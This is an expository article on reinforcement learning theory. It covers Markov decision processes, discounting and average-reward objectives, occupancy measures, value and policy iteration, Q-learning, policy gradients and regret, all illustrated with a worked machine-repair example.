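# Reinforcement learning as the maximisation of cumulative reward: Markov decision processes, regret and misspecified rewards

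## The Markov decision process: states, actions, rewards and policies

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies learning by trial and error. A program, called the agent, takes actions, receives a number (the reward) after each one, and changes its behaviour to collect as much reward as possible over time. Researchers have used it to build programs that play backgammon and Go, to control robots and, more recently, to train language models. It differs from supervised learning, in which the program is given the right answer to every example. As Kaelbling, Littman and Moore noted in their 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning*, the agent is told its immediate reward and the next state, but not which action would have been best in the long run.

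An agent of this kind can fall short in two ways. It may collect less reward than was available because it takes poor actions while it learns. This shortfall is called regret. Or it may collect plenty of reward but still not do what its designer wanted, because the reward described that goal poorly. We need a model of the task to state either problem exactly, and the standard one is the Markov decision process, or MDP.

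The model comes from operations research. *A Markovian Decision Process* (Bellman, 1957) analysed a recurrence that arose in deciding when to replace industrial equipment. Howard (2002) recalled starting from a different problem, the mailing of Sears, Roebuck catalogues. By his account, a model with about 50 states produced a mailing policy worth several million dollars a year in predicted profit. The work led him to policy iteration, a method for computing optimal policies, which he published in 1960.

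### The loop and the model

Time runs in discrete steps. At each step, the agent observes the current state of its environment and picks an action, and the environment returns a reward and a new state. The boundary between agent and environment is partly a matter of convention. *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, places anything the agent cannot change at will in the environment. A robot's motors are therefore part of the environment, and so is the computation of the reward. The agent may know exactly how the reward is computed, but in this model it cannot change that computation, because the reward defines its task.

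A finite MDP has six parts:

- a set of states S;
- a set of actions A, which may differ from state to state;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward function R(s, a), the expected reward for taking action a in state s;
- a starting distribution μ, the probability of beginning in each state;
- either a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, or a horizon H, the number of steps in a run.

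A small example of a Markov decision process is a machine that is either good (G) or broken (B). Its operator can run it carefully or fast in G, but can only repair it in B. The machine starts in G.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | careful | 1 | G |
| G | fast | 2 | G or B, each with probability 0.5 |
| B | repair | −2 | G |

Running fast always gives a higher immediate reward, but half the time it leads to a loss of reward one step later. An operator who looks only at the next reward will never notice this loss.

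### What the Markov property demands

In an MDP, the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, which is called the Markov property. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the chapter of Sutton and Barto's book that sets out the model, treats this property as a requirement on the state rather than a claim about the world. The state must include everything about the past that affects the future.

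Suppose the machine wore out, so that a first fast step broke it with probability 0.2 and a second in a row with probability 0.5. Knowing that the machine is in G would no longer be enough to determine the probability that a fast step breaks it. We can solve this by splitting G into several states, according to how many fast steps the machine has just taken in a row. Bellman's 1957 paper does the same for a machine that can fail from several sources. The state lists, for each source, how many items the machine has produced since anyone last examined it.

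Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of the field, observes that the Markov assumption does not limit generality, since the state can always hold the entire past. But a full history keeps growing, so practitioners look for something smaller. They may keep only the last few observations (called frame stacking when the observations are images), which loses anything older. Or they may use a recurrent neural network, whose internal memory carries a running summary of the past. This often works well, though Murphy notes that such agents typically will not act just to gather information.

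When the agent sees only part of the true state, the principled choice is to track a belief state, which gives a probability for each possible hidden state. The agent updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every observation. If the agent knows the model, the belief state summarises its history well enough to restore the Markov property and contains all the information it needs to act optimally. But computing the belief and the best policy is intractable in all but small problems, so in practice the agent usually works with a state that is only roughly Markov.

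### Policies, returns and values

A policy π is a rule that gives the action, or the probability π(a | s) of each action, in every state. The return is the discounted total reward of one run, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. Because the environment and the policy may both involve chance, the return can vary from run to run, so policies are compared by their expected return. The value V(s) of a policy is the expected return from state s. The value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy after that. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state.

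For the machine, careful running earns 1 at every step, so its value from G is

V(G) = 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ).

Fast running takes two equations, since the machine moves between two states:

V(G) = 2 + γ[½V(G) + ½V(B)]

V(B) = −2 + γV(G)

Equations like these, which tie the value of a state to the values of its successors, are Bellman equations. Putting the expression for V(B) into the equation for V(G) and collecting terms gives V(G)(1 − γ/2 − γ²/2) = 2 − γ. The bracket factors into (1−γ)(1+γ/2), so

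V(G) = (2−γ) / ((1−γ)(1+γ/2)).

Fast running beats careful running when 2 − γ exceeds 1 + γ/2, that is, when γ is below 2/3. At γ = 0.9, careful running is worth 10 and fast running 7.59. If the machine stays the same but the weight on the future drops to γ = 0.5, careful running is worth 2 and fast running 2.4.

We can use Q-values to calculate the effect of a single lapse in care. If γ = 0.9 and the operator normally runs the machine carefully, G is worth 10 and B is worth −2 + 0.9 × 10 = 7. Running fast for one step from G and then returning to careful running has value Q(G, fast) = 2 + 0.9 × (½ × 10 + ½ × 7) = 9.65. The expected return is 0.35 lower than with careful running throughout, even though the fast step earns twice the reward.

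### Three ways of adding up reward

Discounting is only one way to turn a stream of rewards into a single number. If the process never ends, a plain sum of the rewards is infinite for both careful and fast running, so it cannot rank them. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, trace the two usual infinite-horizon objectives, discounted and average reward, to attempts to avoid this problem.

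With a **fixed horizon**, the run lasts a known number of steps H, so the plain sum of rewards is finite. This suits tasks with a deadline. It also suits games and mazes, which end at a time that depends on the play, if the end of the episode is treated as a state that the agent never leaves and that gives zero reward. The best action can depend on how many steps remain. The best plan for the machine is to run carefully until the last step and then run fast, because a breakdown at the end leaves no time for a repair bill. Over ten steps, this plan gives a total reward of 11, compared with 10 for running carefully throughout.

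**Discounted reward.** Discounting suits tasks in which delay makes rewards less valuable or the run may stop without warning. Dewanto and Gallagher describe both interpretations of γ. As a time preference, γ corresponds to an interest rate of (1−γ)/γ per step, or about 11 per cent at γ = 0.9. As a risk of stopping, the process ends with probability 1−γ after every step, and the expected undiscounted total up to that random end exactly equals the discounted value. Under this second interpretation, the threshold of 2/3 means that the machine is worth running fast if it will last, on average, fewer than three steps. Discounting is a poor fit when the chance of stopping depends on what the agent does, because γ is the same for every state and action.

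Discounting also favours policies that reach rewards sooner. In Murphy's illustration, with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies this to training language models, where a mild discount favours the shorter of two equally successful ways of answering. If the discount were too strong, the model would do better by giving up some accuracy for shorter answers.

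Often, though, the task doesn't determine γ, and researchers choose a value because it keeps the sum finite and the mathematics manageable. Kaelbling and colleagues thought tractability was a dominant reason for the attention the discounted model had received. But as the machine example shows, a γ chosen for convenience can determine which policy is optimal.

**Long-run average reward.** For a process that runs on indefinitely, with no natural beginning or end, the average reward per step is the natural measure:

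lim (1/T) × E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r₍T−1₎] as T grows.

Sutton and Barto's example is a bank of ten servers that accepts or turns away customers who pay different prices. Running the machine carefully gives an average reward of 1. Running it fast leaves it in G two-thirds of the time and in B one-third of the time, which gives an average reward of ⅔ × 2 − ⅓ × 2 = ⅔.

The drawback is that temporary rewards, however large, don't affect an infinite average. A machine that starts broken has the same long-run average as one that starts in good order. A second quantity, the bias, measures the difference. *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (2026) defines the optimal bias as the limit, as γ approaches 1, of the optimal discounted value minus 1/(1−γ) times the optimal average. For the machine it is 0 in G and −3 in B, because the repair costs 2 and the operator forgoes a step of careful running worth 1.

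The choice of objective can change which action is best. Kaelbling and colleagues constructed an environment where the only real decision is which of three actions to take at the start. If the agent maximises total reward over a horizon of 5 steps, the first action is best, earning 6 while the others earn nothing. If it maximises discounted reward with γ = 0.9, the second is best, at 59.0 against 58.5 for the third and 16.2 for the first. If it maximises long-run average reward, the third is best, at 11 per step.

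The disagreement fades as the future gets more weight. Every finite MDP has a policy that is optimal for all discount factors close enough to 1. Such a policy is called Blackwell optimal, after the statistician David Blackwell, and it also has the best long-run average reward. For the machine, this policy is careful running, which is optimal for discount factors from 2/3 upwards. The best total reward over a long fixed horizon is also related to the long-run average. Bellman's paper proves, under conditions that rule out negative rewards and impossible transitions, that the best total over N steps grows like N times the best long-run average. The machine breaks both conditions, but its best total from G over N steps is N + 1, which still grows at the best long-run average of 1 per step.

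Researchers disagree about whether discounting should define the goal in tasks that never end. The argument starts from problems with too many states for a table, where the agent has to represent its policy by a formula with far fewer adjustable numbers. There may be no policy, among those the formula can express, that is best in every state, so ranking policies requires deciding how much each state counts. Sutton and Barto show that if each state is weighted by how often the policy visits it, the discounted objective equals the average reward divided by 1−γ, so the discount factor γ does not affect the ranking.

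The machine example confirms this. At γ = 0.5, fast running is worth 2.4 from G and −0.8 from B, which averages to 1.33 with weights of two-thirds and one-third. Careful running has a higher average, 2, even though fast running is better from G. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (2019) concludes that average reward is the proper objective for such tasks. The argument seems right for a process with no privileged starting point. It is much weaker when the task comes with a starting distribution, because the expected discounted return from that start is a good quantity to maximise.

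### Occupancy measures

All three objectives have a common structure, which becomes visible once the bookkeeping changes from steps to states and actions. The occupancy measure of a policy records how often, in expectation and with discounting, the policy takes each action in each state:

d(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ × Pr(sₜ = s and aₜ = a),

where the sum runs over all steps t = 0, 1, 2, … and the first state comes from the starting distribution. The entries add up to 1/(1−γ). Multiplying them by 1−γ turns them into shares of discounted time, and some authors define the measure that way.

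At γ = 0.9, careful running has occupancy 10 on (G, careful) and 0 elsewhere. For fast running, half of the fast steps lead to B one step later, so the occupancy of (B, repair) is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 times that of (G, fast). The two occupancies sum to 10, so they are 6.90 for (G, fast) and 3.10 for (B, repair).

The expected return follows by adding up in a different order. At step t the policy expects to earn the sum, over all states and actions, of Pr(sₜ = s and aₜ = a) × R(s, a). Weighting by γᵗ, summing over t, and collecting the terms that share a state and an action gives

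expected return = Σ d(s, a) × R(s, a), summed over all states and actions.

For fast running this is 6.90 × 2 − 3.10 × 2 = 7.59, as before. The same method works for a fixed horizon if we replace d with the probability of each state and action at each step. For average reward, we replace d with the long-run share of time spent in each state and action, which for fast running was two-thirds in G and one-third in B.

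The occupancy d depends on the policy, the transitions, the start and the discount factor, but not on the reward function. For a fixed policy, the expected return is therefore linear in the reward. Doubling every reward doubles the return, and adding two reward functions adds their returns. A policy's returns under two reward functions R and R′ differ by Σ d(s, a) × (R(s, a) − R′(s, a)). A disagreement about a state the policy never visits has no effect on its return, but a small disagreement about a state it visits constantly can have a large effect.

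The return is linear in the occupancy measure but not in the policy, and *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) uses this contrast to simplify its own problem. At γ = 0.9, an operator who tosses a coin once at the start, then runs the machine either carefully forever or fast forever, expects a return of 8.79, the average of 10 and 7.59. An operator who tosses a coin at every step in G expects 8.57. Both choose between careful and fast with equal probability, but their occupancies differ.

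The operator who tosses the coin only once needs memory to know how it fell. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022) proves that occupancy is well defined for policies with memory too. A policy without memory can match that occupancy by taking each action in proportion to its share of the state's occupancy, π(a | s) = d(s, a) / Σ_b d(s, b). In the machine example, this policy runs fast 41 per cent of the time in G and is also worth 8.79.

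A set of numbers is a possible occupancy only if the total for each state equals its starting probability plus γ times the flow into it from all states and actions. These constraints are linear, and the occupancies that satisfy them form a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape like a polygon in more dimensions (*The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). Finding the best policy then means maximising a linear function over this shape. The maximum always occurs at one or more of the corners, which correspond to policies that never randomise.

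For the machine, the shape is a line segment with careful running at one end and fast running at the other. Changing the reward does not move the segment; it can only change which end scores higher. If the repair reward were −1 instead of −2, fast running would be worth 6.90 × 2 − 3.10 × 1 ≈ 10.69 at γ = 0.9. Careful running would still be worth 10, so it would no longer be optimal.

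## Computing and learning an optimal policy

The machine has only two policies that never randomise, so we could compare them by hand. A task with 40 states and two actions in each has about a trillion such policies, so the standard methods solve equations for the values of states instead of comparing policies one by one. If the agent knows the transition probabilities and rewards, finding an optimal policy is pure computation, usually called planning. Otherwise, the agent has to learn from experience.

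### The Bellman equations

For a fixed policy π, the value of each state satisfies

V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) [R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)].

There is one linear equation per state, so finding the value of a policy means solving a linear system. The optimal values V* satisfy a similar equation, with the best action in place of the policy's average over actions:

V*(s) = maxₐ [R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′)].

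This is the Bellman optimality equation. For the machine at γ = 0.9, the values of careful running (10 in G and 7 in B) solve it, because in G careful running scores 10 in the bracket and fast running scores 9.65. A policy is greedy with respect to a set of values if, in every state, it takes the action with the highest score in the bracket. Any policy that is greedy with respect to V* is optimal.

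*Reinforcement Learning: Theory and Algorithms* (Agarwal, Jiang, Kakade and colleagues, 2022) proves that every discounted MDP has a policy that is optimal from every state at once and needs neither memory nor randomness. By the Markov property, the rewards an agent can still collect depend on its current state and not on how it got there, so it gains nothing by remembering its route. Randomising doesn't help either, because the expected return from a random choice of action is an average over the actions, which can't exceed the return of the best one. An agent that acts greedily on V* therefore loses nothing in the first n steps. Any loss would have to come from later rewards, and discounting shrinks their total to zero as n grows.

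### Value iteration

The maximum makes the optimality equation non-linear, so we can't solve it like an ordinary linear system. Value iteration solves it by repetition. It starts with any guess at the values, puts the guess into the right-hand side of the equation, and takes the result as the next guess. One pass over all the states is a sweep. For the machine at γ = 0.9, starting from zero:

| Sweep | V(G) | V(B) | Preferred action in G | Largest error |
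|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none yet | 10 |
| 1 | 2 | −2 | fast | 9 |
| 2 | 2.8 | −0.2 | careful | 7.2 |
| 3 | 3.52 | 0.52 | careful | 6.48 |
| 10 | 6.90 | 3.90 | careful | 3.10 |
| 50 | 9.95 | 6.95 | careful | 0.05 |

In the second sweep, careful running scores 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, while fast running scores 2 + 0.9 × (½ × 2 − ½ × 2) = 2. With further sweeps, the values of the two states converge to 10 and 7.

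When the sweeps start from zero, the values after k sweeps are the best discounted returns achievable in k steps. Fast running is therefore the best choice in the first sweep, as it is in the last step of the ten-step plan.

The method converges because each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ, which is less than 1. Suppose the current guess is wrong by at most e in every state. The score of an action contains γ times an average of these guesses, so it is wrong by at most γe. The highest score, which becomes the new value, is therefore also wrong by at most γe. The same argument shows that the optimality equation has only one solution. If there were two, a sweep would have to bring them closer together while leaving both unchanged, which is impossible.

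The factor γ also determines how long the computation takes. For rewards between 0 and 1, Agarwal and colleagues show that log(2/((1−γ)²ε))/(1−γ) sweeps are enough to find a policy within ε of optimal in every state. With ε = 0.1, that is about 76 sweeps at γ = 0.9 and about 1,220 at γ = 0.99.

The machine needs far fewer sweeps. The preferred action is right from the second sweep onwards, even though both values are still 7.2 too low at that point, because an error that is the same in every state doesn't change which action looks best.

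### Policy iteration

Howard's policy iteration alternates between two steps. The evaluation step solves the linear equations for the value of the current policy. The improvement step switches to a policy that is greedy with respect to those values. The method stops when the improvement step changes nothing.

Suppose the operator starts by always running fast, with γ = 0.9. Evaluating this policy gives V(G) = 7.59 and V(B) = 4.83. With these values, running carefully in G is worth 1 + 0.9 × 7.59 = 7.83, compared with 7.59 for running fast, so the operator switches to running carefully. Evaluating the new policy gives V(G) = 10 and V(B) = 7. Running fast in G is now worth 9.65, which is less than 10, so the method stops, having reached the optimum after one improvement.

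Switching to the new action can't make the policy worse. If taking the new action for one step and then following the old policy is better than following the old policy throughout, then using the new action for two steps is at least as good as using it for one, and by repeating the argument, so is using it forever. When the improvement step finds nothing to improve, the policy's values satisfy the optimality equation, so the policy is optimal. The method must stop because there are finitely many deterministic policies and it never returns to a worse one.

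A round of policy iteration takes more computation than a sweep of value iteration, because the number of operations needed to solve the linear equations grows with the cube of the number of states. But policy iteration finds an exactly optimal policy. Agarwal and colleagues report that, for any fixed discount factor, the number of rounds is at most polynomial in the number of states and actions. Value iteration has no such bound, because two actions may be so close in value that separating them takes a very large number of sweeps.

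### The linear programme

Occupancy measures give a third method. Since the expected return and the constraints are both linear in the occupancy d, finding the best policy is a linear programme:

maximise Σ d(s, a) R(s, a)

subject to Σₐ d(s, a) = μ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) d(s′, a′) for every state s, and d(s, a) ≥ 0,

where the sum on the right runs over all states s′ and actions a′.

For the machine at γ = 0.9, write c, f and r for the occupancies of careful running, fast running and repair. The programme maximises c + 2f − 2r. The constraint for B is r = 0.45f. Using this to eliminate r from the constraint for G leaves

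0.1c + 0.145f = 1,

and the objective becomes c + 1.1f. With f = 0 the return is 10, and with c = 0 it is 7.59, so the solution is careful running.

As before, the policy chooses each action with probability equal to that action's share of the state's occupancy. That share is undefined in states with zero occupancy, so Agarwal and colleagues assume that every state has some chance of being the starting state.

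The dual of this programme has values as its unknowns instead of occupancies. Its solution is the smallest values that satisfy V(s) ≥ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) for every state and action. In the machine example, the constraint for careful running is V(G) ≥ 1 + 0.9V(G), so V(G) must be at least 10.

Linear programming has a theoretical advantage when γ is close to 1. The bounds for value and policy iteration grow in proportion to 1/(1−γ), whereas the running time of the linear programme depends on the number of digits needed to write γ, and a γ much closer to 1 needs only a few more digits. Further requirements are also easy to add. For example, a cap on the expected discounted number of repairs is one more linear constraint.

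### How errors in values become losses in behaviour

All three methods need a value for every state, or for every state and action. A factory with 20 such machines has 2²⁰ states, more than a million, and one with 40 has about a trillion. For tasks of this size, the values have to be approximated, for example with a neural network, and will be somewhat wrong. It therefore matters whether small errors in the values can lead to very bad behaviour.

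Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, tightened an earlier result by Bertsekas that puts a limit on the damage. If the approximate values are within ε of V* in every state, a policy that is greedy with respect to them loses at most

2γε / (1−γ)

from any starting state, compared with an optimal policy. For ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, this is 1.8.

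Let L be the greedy policy's loss in the state where it loses most. In that state, the greedy action's estimated value is at least as high as the optimal action's. The approximation can overestimate the discounted future value after the greedy action by at most γε and underestimate it after the optimal action by at most γε, so the greedy action is worse by at most 2γε. From the next state onwards, the greedy policy loses at most L, discounted by γ. Hence L ≤ 2γε + γL, which rearranges to the bound L ≤ 2γε/(1 − γ).

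The factor 1/(1−γ) appears because the agent can repeat its mistake at every step. It equals 1 + γ + γ² + …, the sum of the discount weights over all steps. At γ = 0.99, the same error of 0.1 could reduce the discounted return by up to 19.8.

A task with two states shows that the bound can't be improved. In state X, the agent can stay and earn −0.18, or leave for state Y and earn 0. The agent earns nothing more in Y, so both states have an optimal value of 0. Suppose the approximation gives X the value 0.1 and Y the value −0.1. At γ = 0.9, staying scores −0.18 + 0.09 = −0.09 and leaving scores −0.09. An agent that breaks the tie by staying will stay forever and lose 0.18 × 10 = 1.8.

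In most tasks, errors in the values do less harm. In the machine example, careful running looks better as long as the estimated values of G and B differ by more than 2.22, and the true difference is 3. Errors smaller than 0.39 in each value can't change the decision, even in opposite directions, so an error of 0.1 loses no reward. *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) shows more generally that the loss from a single greedy choice is at most twice the error in the values, and that in some problems the loss is zero wherever the best action is better than the others by a large enough margin.

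Once the error is large enough to change the decision, the full loss occurs at once. With estimates of 9.6 for G and 7.4 for B, fast running scores 9.65 and careful running 9.64, so a greedy operator always runs fast. Each fast step loses 0.35, as calculated in the previous section, and fast running has an occupancy of 6.90 on (G, fast). The total loss is therefore 6.90 × 0.35 = 2.41, which is the difference between 10 and 7.59. The bound for an error of 0.4 is 7.2. For any two policies, the difference in returns equals the sum of one policy's one-step losses, measured against the other policy's values and weighted by the first policy's occupancy. Agarwal and colleagues call this the performance difference lemma.

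If the agent approximates Q-values instead, the bound becomes 2ε/(1−γ), because the error enters the comparison between actions without being discounted first. If the agent's reward estimates are also off by up to δ, the numerator grows by 2δ. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) extends the original bound to agents that account for risk as well as the average outcome.

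A policy can lose little discounted reward and still fail completely at the task, as Singh and Yee warned. If the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal 50 steps away and γ = 0.9, the goal is worth about 0.005 at the start, so a policy that never reaches it is within about 0.005 of optimal. The bound is also hard to use because ε depends on the unknown V*. But we can compute an upper limit on ε by dividing the largest change in a sweep of value iteration by 1−γ. For the machine, the values change by 0.72 between the second and third sweeps. Dividing by 0.1 gives 7.2, which is exactly the error after the second sweep.

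### Learning Q-values from experience

An agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities could estimate them by counting, and then plan as if its estimates were correct. Q-learning skips the model and learns the optimal Q-values directly. These are enough to act on, because the best action in a state is the one with the highest Q-value. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in s′, the agent updates one entry of its table:

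Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max_b Q(s′, b)],

where the step size α is between 0 and 1. The bracket is the right-hand side of the optimality equation with two substitutions. A single observed transition replaces the average over next states, and the current estimates replace the true values.

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the estimates converge to the optimal Q-values with probability 1 under four conditions:

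- the rewards are bounded;
- the agent stores a separate number for every state and action;
- it tries every action in every state infinitely often;
- for each state and action, the step sizes add up to infinity, but their squares have a finite sum.

Step sizes of 1, ½, ⅓ and so on satisfy the last condition. They have to shrink because individual observations vary. Suppose the estimates for the machine are already correct, with Q(G, fast) = 9.65. The bracket then equals 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11 if the machine survives the next fast step and 2 + 0.9 × 7 = 8.3 if it breaks. The average is right, but each observation is off by 1.35, so a constant step size would keep the estimate jumping forever. If the step sizes shrank too quickly, however, the agent would stop learning before it had corrected its initial errors.

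Watkins and Dayan's proof that Q-learning converges uses an imaginary deck of cards. Each card records one experience, consisting of the state, action, reward and next state. The agent plays an artificial decision process by drawing from this deck, and the step sizes set the chance of using each card. Watkins and Dayan show that the Q-values after n updates are exactly optimal for the artificial process built from the first n cards. As the deck grows, the rewards and transition probabilities of the artificial process approach those of the real one, so its optimal Q-values approach the real optimal Q-values.

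Having to keep trying every action is a strong requirement, but Watkins and Dayan note that no method could guarantee an optimal policy with less. An operator whose estimates all start at zero and who always picks the action with the highest estimate can miss the optimal policy. If the first step happens to be fast, Q(G, fast) rises above zero and stays there, because even a breakdown gives a bracket of at least 2 − 0.9 × 2 = 0.2. Q(G, careful) stays at zero because the operator never tries careful running. With suitable step sizes, the estimate for fast running settles at 7.59, which is the correct value for the policy the operator follows, but that policy is not optimal.

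A common remedy is to pick a random action with some small probability and the highest-rated action otherwise, a rule called epsilon-greedy. More targeted methods add exploration bonuses to actions that the agent has seldom tried. Q-learning is called an off-policy method because it can learn about the optimal policy while following a different one. Its update uses the value of the best next action, even if the agent takes another. A close relative, SARSA, uses the action the agent actually takes, so its estimates include the reward lost by exploring. If the machine's operator explores by running it fast in 5 per cent of the steps in G, Q-learning still gives G a value of 10, while SARSA gives it 9.83.

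### Adjusting the policy directly

Policy-gradient methods, which developers also use to train language models, learn the policy directly, without having to derive it from Q-values. The policy is a formula with adjustable numbers θ, and the agent changes θ in the direction that increases the expected return J. Finding this direction is difficult because J depends on the transition probabilities, which the agent doesn't know.

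The solution is to work with logarithms. The probability of a whole run is a product of transition probabilities and action probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum. Only the action probabilities depend on θ, and the unknown transition terms vanish when we take the gradient. As Murphy derives, the result is

∇J = E[Σₜ γᵗ Gₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)],

where Gₜ is the discounted reward from step t onwards. The algorithm called REINFORCE runs an episode, computes the sum inside the expectation and moves θ a small step in that direction. Actions that led to high returns become more likely.

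This estimate is correct on average but very noisy. To reduce the noise, the agent subtracts a baseline b(sₜ) from Gₜ. The baseline may depend on the state but not on the action. It leaves the average unchanged because the action probabilities always add up to 1:

Σₐ π(a | s) ∇ log π(a | s) b(s) = b(s) ∇ Σₐ π(a | s) = b(s) ∇1 = 0.

Suppose the operator of the machine runs carefully with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and θ = 0, so both actions in G are equally likely. At γ = 0.9 this policy is worth 8.57 from G, with Q(G, careful) = 8.71 and Q(G, fast) = 8.43. The gradient of log π is ½ for careful running and −½ for fast running. If we use these exact Q-values in place of sampled returns, a visit to G contributes 4.36 to the gradient when the operator runs carefully and −4.21 when the operator runs fast. The average contribution is only 0.07. Subtracting a baseline of 8.57 from the Q-values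 makes the contribution 0.07 whichever action the operator takes.

In practice the agent has only sampled returns, so randomness in each run still adds noise, and the agent must also learn the baseline. Actor-critic methods learn it with a second set of adjustable numbers that estimates V. In general, following the gradient leads only to a policy that small changes can't improve, which may not be the best one. Rawat (2026) cautions in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* that reinforcement learning algorithms can settle on a suboptimal policy without giving any sign of it.

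### Reward lost on the way

Guaranteed convergence to the optimum does not limit how much reward the agent loses before reaching it. Rawat contrasts the geometric convergence of planning with the much slower convergence guaranteed for learning from samples. But even a guaranteed rate describes only the error in the estimates, and an agent with excellent estimates can still behave badly.

Suppose an operator uses Q-learning and picks a random action 10 per cent of the time, indefinitely. With suitable step sizes, the estimates converge to the optimal Q-values. Even once they are accurate, the operator still runs fast in 5 per cent of the steps in G, and the long-run average reward is 0.976 instead of 1. The operator therefore loses about 24,000 in reward per million steps for as long as the random actions continue.

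The operator could make the random actions rarer over time, but slowly enough to keep trying every action in every state infinitely often. Behaviour would then become optimal in the limit as well. But the convergence theorem does not bound how long this takes. An operator who ran the machine fast for the first million steps, and only then began to explore, would satisfy all of the theorem's conditions, but would by then have lost about 333,000 in reward compared with careful running.

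## Regret: measuring the shortfall from the optimal policy

Regret is the total reward lost relative to the optimal policy. It distinguishes an operator who finds that policy within a hundred steps from one who runs the machine fast for a million steps before exploring, even if both find it in the end.

The definition is simplest when the task comes in episodes. Before each episode, the learner picks a policy based on everything it has observed so far. It follows this policy for H steps, and then the task starts again. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, define the regret over K episodes as

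Regret(K) = Σₖ [V*(sₖ) − Vₖ(sₖ)],

where sₖ is the starting state of episode k, V* is the optimal value and Vₖ is the value of the policy the learner plays in that episode. No term can be negative, because no policy has a higher value than an optimal one. The definition uses expected returns instead of the rewards the learner happens to collect, so a bad policy that gets lucky still adds to the regret.

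With ten-step episodes, the best plan is to run the machine carefully for nine steps and then fast for one, which returns 11. An operator who always runs it carefully gets 10, so regret grows by 1 per episode. An operator who always runs it fast gets 7.55 on average, so regret grows by an average of 3.45 per episode.

Both operators have regret proportional to K, so they never improve. If regret grows more slowly than K, the average shortfall per episode, Regret(K)/K, shrinks to zero. For example, a learner whose regret is 10√K loses an average of 1 per episode over the first 100 episodes, 0.1 over the first 10,000 and 0.01 over the first million, although its total regret grows without limit.

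### Exploring and exploiting

A bandit is an MDP with only one state. The name comes from slot machines. A gambler faces a row of them, each with its own unknown average payout, and picks one to play in each round. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) gives the example of a news website that picks a headline for each new visitor, with a reward of 1 if the visitor clicks.

Since the state never changes, an action has no consequences beyond its own reward. Choosing action a costs the gap Δ(a), the difference between the best average reward and the average reward of a. If the learner chooses a N(a) times, then

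Regret = Σₐ Δ(a) × N(a).

Suppose an editor has two headlines, and visitors click on one 60 per cent of the time and on the other 50 per cent. The editor loses an expected 0.1 clicks each time they show the weaker headline, so they want to drop it as early as possible, but they can only find out which one is weaker by showing both.

If the editor stops testing too early, regret can keep growing indefinitely. Suppose the editor shows each headline once and then always shows the one with the higher click rate so far. With probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, the weaker headline gets a click on its first showing and the stronger one doesn't. The stronger headline then has a click rate of 0, while the weaker one's rate stays above 0, so the editor never shows the stronger headline again. The expected regret is therefore at least 0.02 per visitor, however long the website runs. *A survey on multi-player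 bandits* (2022) attributes the regret of purely greedy choice, which generally grows in proportion to time, to this kind of early bad luck.

Exploring is harder in an MDP with several states, because the agent has to reach a state before it can try anything there. Chen and colleagues note that the agent may not know which states it can reach or how to reach them. The machine's operator, for example, can only find out what a repair costs by running the machine fast until it breaks.

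### How one-step losses add up

In a bandit, regret is the number of bad choices times the average reward lost per bad choice. The performance difference lemma from the previous section extends this to MDPs, where a bad choice also affects later states. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) credits the lemma to Howard in 1960 and to Kakade and Langford in 2002.

The one-step loss of an action is V*(s) − Q*(s, a), the expected return the agent gives up by taking action a once and acting optimally afterwards. For any policy with value V and occupancy measure d, the lemma says that

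V*(s₀) − V(s₀) = Σ d(s, a) × [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)], summed over all states and actions.

The proof, as in *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025), follows a single run of the policy. Since Q*(s, a) is the expected value of the reward plus γ times V* at the next state, the one-step loss at step t is the expected value of V*(sₜ) − rₜ − γV*(sₜ₊₁). Discounting these terms and adding them up gives

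[V*(s₀) − r₀ − γV*(s₁)] + γ[V*(s₁) − r₁ − γV*(s₂)] + …

The −γV*(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the γV*(s₁) from the second, and the later V* terms cancel in the same way. This leaves V*(s₀) − (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …), whose expected value is V*(s₀) − V(s₀). By the definition of occupancy, the expected discounted sum of the one-step losses is also Σ d(s, a) × [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)], so this sum equals V*(s₀) − V(s₀).

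For the machine at γ = 0.9, repairing in B has no one-step loss, because it is the only action available there. The whole gap of 2.41 between careful and fast running therefore comes from the fast policy's 6.90 discounted visits to G, each of which loses 0.35.

We have to count the visits made under the worse policy. Careful running makes 10 discounted visits to G, but an operator who runs fast makes fewer because some of the time goes to repairs, so 10 × 0.35 would overstate the gap. We can use the better policy's visits instead if we measure each step against the worse policy's values. If the operator normally runs fast, a single careful step raises the expected return from G by 0.241, and 10 × 0.241 is again 2.41.

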